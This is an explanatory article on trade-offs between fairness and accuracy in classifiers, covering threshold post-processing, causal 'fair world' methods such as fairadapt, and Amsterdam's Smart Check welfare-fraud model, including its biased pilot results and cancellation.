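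Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples, described in the previous section, still show that thresholds can fail badly when the original model has lost useful information. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) cites a condition that rules this out, called multicalibration. It requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcome rates within many overlapping subgroups, not just on average.

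Combining in-processing with post-processing doesn't usually help either. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with an in-processing method until they reached a set level of fairness, then post-processed them. The results generally fell between those of each method used alone.

### A test on privacy-protected data

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared the three approaches on models trained with synthetic data. An organisation that can't share real records may publish synthetic ones with a guarantee called differential privacy. Changing one real person's record can then alter the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.05 when ε = 0.05. The guarantee requires adding noise, which can hide the patterns a fairness method needs.

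They used four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, with three learning algorithms and 12 values of ε from 0.05 to 20. They tested eight fairness methods and repeated everything with 20 random seeds. To compare methods, they combined performance and unfairness into one score:

√[0.5 × (1 − performance)² + 0.5 × gap²].

Performance was either accuracy or the F1-score, which balances missed positives against false alarms. The gap was the difference in either positive rates or true positive rates. When the best results from each approach were compared for each combination, post-processing scored better than pre-processing in 72.8% of comparisons and better than in-processing in 79.2%.

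However, the average lead over pre-processing was only 0.02. The score also trades accuracy against the gap at a fixed rate, so it doesn't compare methods at the same bound. Failing to do so was one of the errors that Cruz and Hardt had corrected. A bank with τ = 0.05 can't accept a method that leaves a gap of 0.08, however accurate it is.

Post-processing also had an advantage because the researchers set its thresholds with real records, while the models learned from synthetic ones. The conclusions stayed the same when they repeated the test using privacy-protected records to set the thresholds. The researchers suggest that post-processing is less affected by noise because it adjusts decisions directly, whereas the other approaches have to learn the correction from distorted records.

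Reweighing was the most reliable of the pre-processing methods, especially for gaps in positive rates, though it lost some accuracy. Attribute repair changed little, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi put down to a uniform data format that did not suit it. Learned fair representations closed the gaps almost completely but lost much more accuracy, and on some COMPAS runs the new records contained only one of the two outcomes, so a classifier had nothing to learn.

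### When thresholds make the gap wider

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, looked for cases in which post-processing backfires. Narla applied a popular program, Fairlearn's *ThresholdOptimizer*, to 21 combinations of task and model, covering eight prediction tasks in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education.

When the program's target was equal positive rates, it narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2. Where the gap had been below 0.05, it widened it in 3 of 4 cases. In a model predicting defaults on agricultural loans, for example, the gap between types of business grew from 0.009 to 0.031.

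These three failures wouldn't matter to a user with τ = 0.05. The gap was already within that bound before the adjustment, so there was no reason to intervene, and it stayed within the bound afterwards. The 14 cases with large gaps are more worrying, because only six ended within 0.05, and five of those six used the same law school data.

Small groups caused part of the problem. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest positive rates, however few people they contained. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a decision about one person could determine the result. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases, but it was still between 0.08 and 0.20 in the COMPAS and American Community Survey tests.

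The program also set its thresholds on the records the model had learned from. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores for them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. On a small dataset of school students, setting the thresholds this way raised the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla set them on records kept out of training, the gap fell to 0.007.

The program also maximized balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal importance even if one is rare, whereas the original models used an ordinary 50% threshold. In the consumer lending data, a gradient boosting model had predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. The adjustment made the income groups equal by raising that share to about 40% in each, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

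The change of goal also makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. In one version of the law school test, the adjustment cut the gap by 96% to 97% for all three models. It lowered accuracy by about 15 points for logistic regression, 16 for gradient boosting and 1 for a random forest. Narla acknowledges that these losses combine the effects of the constraint and the new goal. Unprocessing would separate the two effects by first choosing thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy without any fairness constraint.

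### Rules for a fair comparison

An engineer who wants to compare methods, or check a vendor's claims, can avoid these problems by following six rules:

- Give every method equally good scores to start from, or unprocess the models first.
- Compare accuracy at the same bound.
- Keep the same goal, such as accuracy or balanced accuracy, with and without the constraint.
- Set thresholds on records that the model did not learn from, and measure the result on a third set. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes another fairness toolkit, also recommends enforcing fairness on separate data because overfitting distorts the error rates.
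- Report the size of each group and the uncertainty of its rates.
- Give every method the same information when it makes decisions, including group membership.

Cruz and Hardt's experiment satisfies the first four. It falls short of the fifth because the paper gives confidence intervals for the overall results but not the number of people in each group. It doesn't satisfy the sixth either, because post-processing needed each person's race to apply the right threshold, while a method such as exponentiated gradient doesn't need it to make predictions.

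### Estimating the cost of a bound

If decisions may use group membership, an engineer doesn't need to try every fairness method to estimate how much accuracy would be lost by meeting a bound τ. They can train the most accurate model possible, set its thresholds to meet the bound, and measure how much accuracy falls on new records. A more elaborate method is worth considering only if it loses less accuracy.

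Cruz and Hardt tested this approach only for error rates, but theory gives reason to expect it to work for positive rates too. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) shows that when the true probabilities are known, the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap within a given bound again uses a threshold for each group.

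They also design a pre-processing method that can reach the same optimum in theory. Like reweighing, it changes the share of each combination of group and label in the data. It chooses the shares so that the most accurate classifier for the altered data is also the most accurate one within the bound for the real population, whereas reweighing aims for a gap of zero in the data. The weak results of existing pre-processing methods may therefore be due to flaws in those methods rather than in pre-processing in general.

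Zeng and colleagues also prove that each further equal reduction of the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This is because two classifiers can be combined at random. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.20, and closing it lowers accuracy by two points. Using the fair version for a random 75% of applicants and the original for the rest gives a gap of 0.05 and loses 1.5 points. The most accurate classifier with a gap of 0.05 is at least as accurate as this combination, so limiting the gap to 0.05 lowers accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

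The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the data and on which groups are compared. On the income task, the most accurate model's error rates differed by up to 0.38 across four racial groups, but by only 0.16 between white and Black respondents. When Cruz and Hardt compared just these two groups, the differences on the employment and address tasks were already below 0.01, so limiting them to 0.05 would not reduce accuracy.

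### If decisions may not use group membership

Separate thresholds are impossible if the law forbids using group membership to make decisions, or if the organisation doesn't know it. An engineer who has this information for past cases can still use it to build the classifier. The most accurate rule then adjusts each person's threshold according to how strongly their other attributes suggest one group or the other. For a bound on the gap in positive rates, formulas in Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, give

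threshold = 0.5 + k × [P(c+ | attributes) − P(c+)],

where the engineer chooses k to meet the bound. Suppose half of the applicants are men and k is 0.4. Someone whose attributes make it certain that he is a man faces a threshold of 0.70, and someone who is certainly a woman faces 0.30. If the attributes suggest a 75% chance of being a man, the threshold is 0.60. A woman whose record looks like a typical man's therefore gets no help, and a man whose record looks like a typical woman's benefits from the lower threshold.

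How much accuracy this costs depends on how well the attributes reveal the group. Hou and Zhang measured it for a bound on the difference in true positive rates. They calculated the lowest possible error rate in a simulated population:

| Bound on the difference | Group membership used | Group membership not used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| 0.08 | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Tightening the bound lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when the classifier could use group membership and by 4.6 points when it could not. On the Adult data, however, the method was wrong about 15% of the time in both cases, for every bound from 0.04 to 0.10, probably because the other columns are enough to predict most people's sex.

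Their method also leaves a safety margin so that the difference will stay within the bound for new people about 95% of the time. In the simulation without group membership, an earlier method from Zeng and colleagues aimed for a bound of 0.08, but the difference averaged 0.097 and exceeded 0.20 in the worst 5% of runs. With Hou and Zhang's margin, the difference exceeded 0.091 in only 5% of runs, but the error rate was 31.2% instead of 27.2%.

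Ţifrea and colleagues' correction is another option, because it depends on a person's other attributes and not on their group. A lender that buys scores from an outside company can set thresholds using the scores, groups and outcomes of past borrowers, but to apply this correction it would also need those attributes for each new applicant.

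## Accuracy against which labels: two causal studies that disagree about the cost

Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy against recorded labels, as most researchers do. If prejudice shaped those labels, a classifier that corrects for it will seem less accurate than one that repeats it.

Suppose prejudice led the employer to make two wrong decisions among the ten job applicants, rejecting the native high-school graduate who applied in education and hiring the non-native man who applied in healthcare. Massaging changed the labels of exactly these two people.

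| Classifier | Gap | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the recorded outcomes | 0.40 | 100% | 80% |
| Reproduces the corrected outcomes | 0 | 80% | 100% |

Closing the gap lowers accuracy by 20 points on one set of labels and raises it by 20 points on the other. But we can't tell from the records that prejudice decided those two outcomes. If the employer was right about both people, the second classifier makes two mistakes.

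Biased labels can also distort the measured gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a test in which models learned to outline part of each photograph of a celebrity, and the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training outlines. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% measured on the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% on clean labels.

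Better labels can sometimes improve accuracy and fairness together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) sets out the usual argument for a trade-off, which is that if nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-off group, equal error rates require worse predictions for everyone else. It also cites work that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in existing data. Adriaensen and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a celebrity's mouth was slightly open, using labels that other researchers had cleaned. Measured on clean labels, its F1-score was about 10% higher than that of a network trained on the original labels.

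Anyone can check whether a mouth is open in a photograph by looking again, but it is much harder to find out which loans a bank would have approved if race had never affected anyone's life.

### A world without effects of group membership

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, score classifiers on labels from such an imagined world. They take the idea from *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022), which calls such a world fictitious and normatively desired (FiND). In this world, the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other attributes. In the loan example, a high income would still help an applicant, but race would no longer influence postcode, income or the bank's decision.

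If the protected attribute also has no causes, the labels in this world are independent of it, so both groups have the same share of positive labels. Equal error rates, equal positive rates and predictive parity no longer conflict. The most accurate classifier has no gap, so bounding the gap does not reduce accuracy.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. The hard part is constructing the fair world from real records, which Leininger and colleagues do with two existing methods.

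### Fairadapt: keeping each person's rank

Fairadapt, which Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) present in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, gives members of one group the values they would have had in the other, assuming that they would have kept their rank. In one of the paper's examples, sex affects education and salary, education affects salary, and the label is whether a person repays a loan. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

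1. A woman has 14 years of education, which puts her ahead of 70% of women. A man at that rank has 15 years, so her new value is 15.
2. She earns €38,000, more than 60% of women with 14 years of education. A man at that rank among those with 15 years earns €46,000, which becomes her new salary.
3. The method adapts her label too, comparing women who have her original education and salary with men who have her new ones.

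The steps follow the arrows of the causal graph, so each step can use the new values from the one before. The ranks come from a variant of random forests that predicts whole distributions.

Feldman and colleagues' attribute repair also preserves ranks, but it treats each column separately. So it changed nothing in the earlier example, where men passed both tests or neither and every woman passed exactly one. If the graph has an arrow from the first test to the second, fairadapt compares second-test results among people with the same first result, and gives the women the men's pattern of passing both tests or neither.

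A yes-or-no label doesn't rank people who received the same decision, so the method chooses at random which labels to change. If lenders refuse 50% of women with certain attributes and 30% of the corresponding men, the method keeps all the women's approvals and changes each of their refusals to an approval with probability (0.50 − 0.30)/0.50 = 0.40.

Users can exempt attributes if they consider it legitimate for sex to influence the outcome through them. Plečko and Meinshausen adapt the labels partly because of these exemptions. If the labels still contained the full effect of sex, a classifier could recover that effect from an exempted attribute that correlates with sex, even if the attribute has no influence on the outcome.

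Nobody can test the assumption that a woman would have kept her rank had she been a man. If it is wrong, individuals may get the wrong values, but the predictions still have the same distribution for both sexes as long as the graph is correct and no attributes are exempted.

### Residual-based warping

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, use simpler models that predict only an average. Suppose sex and age both affect how much people ask to borrow. To adjust the amount for a 40-year-old woman, again with invented numbers, an engineer would:

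1. Train one model to predict the amount from age among women, and another among men.
2. Subtract the women's prediction from her actual amount. She asks for €3,000 and the model predicts €2,600, so her residual is €400.
3. Find the rank of this residual among the women's residuals, say the 75th percentile.
4. Find the men's residual at the same rank, say €600.
5. Add it to the men's prediction for her age. If that is €3,500, her new amount is €4,100.

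The method adjusts the other affected attributes and the label in the same way. It assumes that residuals have the same spread at every age, which is often untrue for amounts of money.

As with attribute repair, the engineer must transform each new applicant's attributes too, which requires knowing the applicant's sex.

Bothmann and colleagues consider it equally fair to move women to the men's level, men to the women's level, or both groups to a level in between. These options differ mainly in how they shift everyone's predictions up or down. A bank with a fixed cut-off would therefore approve more or fewer loans depending on which option it used, even though the definition of fairness does not favor any of them.

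### Does the trade-off disappear?

Bothmann and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 simulated credit datasets, each with 10,000 training records. They measured the gap between men's and women's average predicted chance of being a good risk. In a second test, sex also affected age, but the causal graph given to the methods left out that effect.

| Causal graph | Gap before | After warping | After fairadapt |
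|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.112 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| One arrow missing | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.056 |

With the correct graph, both methods removed nearly all of the gap on average, and warping varied less between runs. Warping had an advantage in this comparison because its models had the same mathematical form as the formulas that generated the data. When the arrow was missing from the graph, fairadapt's average gap exceeded a bound of 0.05.

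Leininger and colleagues then tested the claim about accuracy in 25 further simulations. They trained boosted decision trees on the recorded data and gradually increased a penalty on the gap until the gap fell below 0.01. As the penalty increased, the AUC fell on recorded test data but rose on data from the true fair world, which a simulation can supply, and on test data transformed by fairadapt or warping.

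They repeated the test on 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The pattern was the same, although the changes in AUC were small.

Finally, they trained models without any penalty on each version of the data and tested them on the same version.

| Data for training and testing | Simulation: gap | Simulation: AUC | Wisconsin: gap | Wisconsin: AUC |
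|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.175 | 0.887 | 0.191 | 0.716 |
| True fair world | 0.013 | 0.897 | unknown | unknown |
| Fairadapt | 0.018 | 0.886 | 0.011 | 0.712 |
| Warping | 0.018 | 0.893 | 0.006 | 0.713 |

Both methods bring the gap well within a bound of 0.05 with almost no change in AUC. But each AUC measures agreement with a different set of labels, so the similar figures don't show that the fairer models are equally good at the same task.

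In the Wisconsin data, fairadapt's label changes raised the approval rate for Black applicants from 48.6% to 67.7%, which means turning roughly 830 refusals into approvals. The data don't show whether these were the applicants lenders had wrongly refused. Besides race, Leininger and colleagues used only loan amount, loan purpose, debt ratio, age and sex, so the methods couldn't account for credit history when changing labels.

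Leininger and colleagues treat the rising AUC as evidence that the transformed data resemble the fair world, but this evidence is weak. A model with equal predictions for both groups will tend to score better on any labels with equal approval rates, even if someone chose the extra approvals by lottery. Equal rates are necessary for the fair world but don't show that the right people's labels changed.

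### The cost of removing each path

Plečko, who helped create fairadapt, and Bareinboim reached a very different conclusion in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024). They kept the recorded labels and calculated how much removing each part of the gap reduces accuracy. Besides direct and indirect effects, they considered a spurious effect, which arises when groups differ in attributes that group membership does not cause. For example, if the men in a dataset happen to be older and pay rises with age, part of the pay gap is spurious.

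For any set S of these effects, they look for the most accurate predictor in which the effects in S are zero and the others are as large as in the recorded outcomes. The second condition prevents a model from making up for a forbidden path by relying more heavily on a permitted one. If S′ contains S and one further effect, the path-specific excess loss of removing that effect is

loss of the best predictor for S′ − loss of the best predictor for S.

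Here is an invented example. A firm employs equal numbers of men and women, and salaries in thousands of euros follow the formula

salary = constant + 4 (if a man) + 3 × years of experience + random variation.

Men have two more years of experience than women on average, and the standard deviation within each sex is one year. The pay gap is 10, of which 4 comes directly from sex and 6 comes through experience. The loss below is the increase in mean squared error, for predictors that are weighted sums of the attributes.

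| Effects removed | Remaining gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Direct | 6 | 4 |
| Indirect | 4 | 18 |
| Both | 0 | 34 |

How the total loss of 34 divides between the direct and indirect effects depends on which is removed first. If the direct effect is removed first, it accounts for 4 and the indirect effect for 30. In the opposite order, the indirect effect accounts for 18 and the direct effect for 16. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which gives 10 for the direct effect and 24 for the indirect effect. This average is the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

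They then divide the reduction in the gap by the loss. This ratio is 4/10 = 0.40 for the direct effect and 6/24 = 0.25 for the indirect effect, so removing the direct effect narrows the gap more per unit of loss. An engineer with a bound may not need to remove all of the direct effect. Halving it from 4 to 2 results in a loss of only 1, a quarter of the loss from removing it completely.

For real data, Plečko and Bareinboim trained neural networks with a penalty on the unwanted effects, and used separate records to choose the smallest penalty that seemed sufficient. These are their approximate results, averaged over the possible orders. The loss is the increase in typical error on a logarithmic scale for salaries, and the reduction in AUC for the other two datasets.

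| Dataset and groups | Effect removed | Loss | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government salaries, men and women | Direct | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| | Indirect | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Spurious | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| COMPAS, white and non-white defendants | Indirect | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| | Spurious | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Credit card defaults, men and women | Indirect | 0.05 | 0.015 |

On the salary data, removing the direct effect lowered accuracy only slightly and narrowed the gap most. Removing the spurious effect lowered accuracy and widened the gap. On the COMPAS data, removing the direct effect barely lowered accuracy. On the credit card data, removing either effect did not detectably lower accuracy, because both were already close to zero.

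Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and utility are "almost always" in tension from a causal perspective. In a May 2024 version, they had written "always" and said that they directly refuted research that found no trade-off. They point out that such research often uses equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies. When predictions are good, equalizing the error rates may therefore reduce utility very little.

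The loss of accuracy they found is expected, since a restriction can't improve the most accurate predictor on the labels it was chosen to match. Their result adds the size of the loss and the effects that account for it.

The loss also depends on how strictly removal is defined. In the salary example, the predictor with both effects removed ignores experience. A predictor that compares each person's experience with the average for their own sex also has no gap, and its loss is 25 rather than 34. Plečko and Bareinboim's definition excludes this predictor because the predictor treats a man and a woman with the same experience differently. Fairadapt and warping also make this kind of adjustment, because they preserve each person's rank within their own group.

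### Which labels should count

The salary example can also show why the studies disagree. In a fair world that moves women to the men's level, every woman would earn 10 more. One predictor could match recorded salaries as closely as possible, while another could add two years to each woman's experience and then apply the men's formula to everyone.

| Predictor | Loss on recorded salaries | Loss on fair-world salaries |
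|---|---|---|
| Matches recorded salaries | 0 | 50 |
| Uses the men's level for everyone | 50 | 0 |

Both studies can therefore be right about the same predictor, and which loss matters depends on what the prediction is for. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine the government using its predictions to set new employees' pay. If past pay was unfair, the loss of 50 on recorded salaries arises only because the new predictor raises every woman's salary by the €10,000 she was underpaid, so it is no reason to keep the old predictor.

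A bank that predicts repayment is in a different position, because its losses, and the harm to a borrower who defaults, depend on what happens in the real world. A woman might have been able to repay a loan if discrimination had not lowered her salary, but she has to repay it from the salary she has. Leininger and colleagues' claim that the trade-off disappears is therefore misleading for their own running example, the risk of not repaying a loan. There is less reason to copy the Wisconsin labels, which record lenders' decisions, but the data don't show how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid.

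The studies also differ over which paths to remove. Leininger and colleagues treat every causal path from the protected attribute as unjustified, and leave a version that permits some paths to future work. A bank that considers income a legitimate reason for a refusal would have no use for labels based on altered incomes. Plečko and Bareinboim report a cost for each kind of effect and let the user decide which to remove. In their credit card example, an imaginary bank keeps the indirect effect because it reflects customers' spending behaviour, and so loses no accuracy.

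Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) have since taken work on the fair world in this direction. In *Privilege Scores*, they subtract a person's prediction in the fair world from the one in the real world, then divide the difference among paths. In their invented example, a mortgage applicant named Amina has a predicted chance of repayment of 0.30 in the real world and 0.97 in the fair one. The bank could argue that the part of the difference due to her career is legitimate, and she could challenge the rest.

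Independent evidence can sometimes settle which labels are right. The researchers who asked biased annotators to guess students' results also had the real exam results. A lender could ask reviewers to reassess a random sample of old applications without knowing the applicants' race, and then score each classifier against the reviewers' decisions. The reassessment might reveal unfair refusals, but it wouldn't show what an applicant would have earned without discrimination at work.

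### What each study needs from the causal graph

Fairadapt and warping need a detailed graph because its arrows determine the order of the steps and which people to compare. Leininger and colleagues also assume that nothing causes the protected attribute and that no hidden factor influences several of the other attributes.

Plečko and Bareinboim's method requires less detail. An engineer only has to separate the attributes that group membership may influence from those it does not, without specifying the arrows inside either set. Group membership and the attributes it does not influence may share hidden causes, but the method assumes there are no other hidden common causes.

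Even this simpler division can be disputed. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of an attribute that the protected attribute does not influence, but Zhang and colleagues' loan graph has an arrow from race to zip code. Moving zip code from one set to the other would turn part of the spurious effect into an indirect one. A bank that had agreed to remove only indirect effects would then have to change its decisions, even though its data and customers were the same.

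## Amsterdam's welfare model: reweighted data in a live pilot

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag applications for social assistance that seemed to need investigation. Being flagged is the unwanted outcome, so a false positive is an applicant flagged needlessly. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and an investigation can delay money that people need.

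The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city projection that the model would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

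The most detailed public analysis is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and documentation from the city. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals.

### The model and its labels

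Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) explain in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that this type of model scores each attribute separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much an applicant's income, for example, contributed to the total. But it is still hard to explain why a given income produces a given score, especially to an applicant who wants to challenge it.

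The model used 15 inputs. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), lists information about housing, home address, earlier benefits, income and assets. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins such as postcodes, though it knew that other inputs might still correlate with those traits. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether each flag was justified, a second investigated the justified ones, and a third decided on benefits.

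The training data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations. The label recorded whether city staff judged an application "investigation-worthy", not whether they found fraud. A flag counted as correct if staff agreed the application deserved further investigation, and the city admitted this judgment was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

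### Four ways to count the errors

The city tested the first version in May 2022 on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city compared groups by their false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, needlessly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often.

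Lighthouse also published results on three other measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The rates are consistent with a group of about 876 Dutch and 345 non-Dutch people, so 95% margins of error can be estimated.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% | 18.5 ± 6.1 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% | 4.0 ± 4.6 |
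| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% | 18.0 ± 9.2 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% | −6.3 ± 8.8 |

On the city's measure, the gap is within a bound of 0.05 and could be due to chance. But among people whom staff considered not worth investigating, the model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch applicants, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

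The two measures differ because

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group not worth investigating.

Staff judged that about 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group were not worth investigating. Because this share is smaller among non-Dutch people, the city's measure misses much of the difference in how the model treated the two groups. If staff were too quick to label non-Dutch applications as suspicious, some wrong flags would also count as correct, and the measure would understate the difference even more.

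About half of the people in these figures were labelled "investigation-worthy", as in the training data. The figures may therefore describe old investigations that the city held out for testing rather than the newer applications.

### Reweighting by nationality

The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. Kamiran and Calders's formula moves the weights in the same directions when the non-Western group has the label more often.

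After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which persisted. Lighthouse found that full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting widened this difference, which the city had not checked for. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

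A more accurate model could narrow several of the gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they need investigation.

### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse dates the pilot to June to August, while the register entry gives a planned period of April to July.

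The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test. The model also led to more investigations than before, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favourably that the final evaluation found better performance than the old method and fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse's account of the performance is more convincing because it draws on a separate analysis and explains why the model flagged too many people. However, the city reasonably describes the bias results as inconclusive, given the numbers involved.

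If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least 18% of the men. Testing more characteristics also raises the chance of finding at least one significant gap where none exists. Lighthouse tested eight, and if they were unrelated, that chance would be about one in three. The risk here was smaller because several of the characteristics overlap, such as being under 30 and being under 40.

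### Why the gaps reversed

Chance could explain part of the reversal. The city's measure had a margin of error of nearly five points, so it could miss a moderate gap in either direction. Both the original gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people and any evidence that reweighting had closed it were therefore uncertain. But chance is a poor explanation for why the model flagged too many people overall.

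A change in the population explains that excess better. The model learned from cases in which more than half of the people were investigation-worthy, then scored all incoming applications, where far fewer were. A cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for these applications. Lighthouse considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off.

The lower share of investigation-worthy applications doesn't explain which groups the model wrongly flagged more often, though. If reweighting had equalized the false positive share at 15% in data like those in the table, the model would flag 37% of non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating and 28% of Dutch ones. If only 10% of each group in the pilot had been worth investigating, the false positive shares would have risen to about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones. But in the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch people more often.

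The pilot applicants may have differed from the people in the training data in other ways that matter more. The training data included only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, so it left out ordinary applications that raised no suspicion. The model's rules could have worked badly for Dutch applicants or women in that larger population. We can't test this with the published totals, because they don't show applicants' incomes, housing or other inputs.

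Reweighting may also have overcorrected. The standard formula is designed to equalize flagging rates, while the city wanted the same share of each group to be wrongly flagged. If the model had flagged 40% of both groups and each group's share of wrong flags had stayed as in the table, it would have wrongly flagged 15.8% of Dutch people and 13.3% of non-Dutch people. The tests before the pilot showed no such gap, but they may have been too small to detect it. Balanced training data also don't guarantee balanced predictions, because a classifier introduces its own errors.

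Biased labels are harder to assess as an explanation. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, they would confirm more of the flags against them, and Dutch applicants would seem to receive more of the wrong flags. This fits the results of both the pilot and the caseworkers' own process. But staff judgments also determined which flags were wrong in the first test, when non-Dutch applicants received more of them. Biased labels could explain the reversal only if something else changed, such as how strictly staff judged applications once their decisions had real consequences.

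The last explanation is that correcting for nationality harmed groups the city had left out of the correction. This is well supported for parents, because Lighthouse compared the model before and after reweighting and saw the gap widen. It is less convincing for women, because men still had more wrong flags after reweighting and the reversal appeared only in the pilot. It can't explain the gap against Dutch nationals, because the city corrected for nationality.

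The data the city gave Lighthouse cover both versions of the model and three datasets: the training and test records, the applications used before the pilot, and the pilot itself. Comparing the two versions on the same people isolates the effect of reweighting, while differences between datasets combine the effects of new applicants, changes in how staff judged them, and chance. The totals don't include an independent check on the labels. They also cover only one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether women with a migration background, for example, fared worse than other women.

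The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding can explain, although the overall findings were the same.

### Stopping the pilot

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024 not to continue. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

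Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in enough applications to roughly halve the margins of error. The larger sample would have made it clearer whether the gaps were real, but not whether the labels were right.

Some critics would have opposed Smart Check even if it had shown no gaps between groups. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, called for the project to end in March 2022. The city removed year of birth as an input after the council objected to it. But the council also objected to the lack of democratic control, and considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

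Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting for one characteristic could still leave discrimination against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. He also questioned whether a government should judge people by patterns in others' past behaviour. Amnesty International goes further in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), concluding from more than a decade of research that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in areas including social security.

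Meuwese and colleagues are less opposed in principle. They describe how an expert panel advising on a similar system in Rotterdam accepted risk profiling under strict conditions and recommended combining it with manual selection and random checks. But they note that Amsterdam never made clear why it needed machine learning when simpler rules would have been easier to explain.

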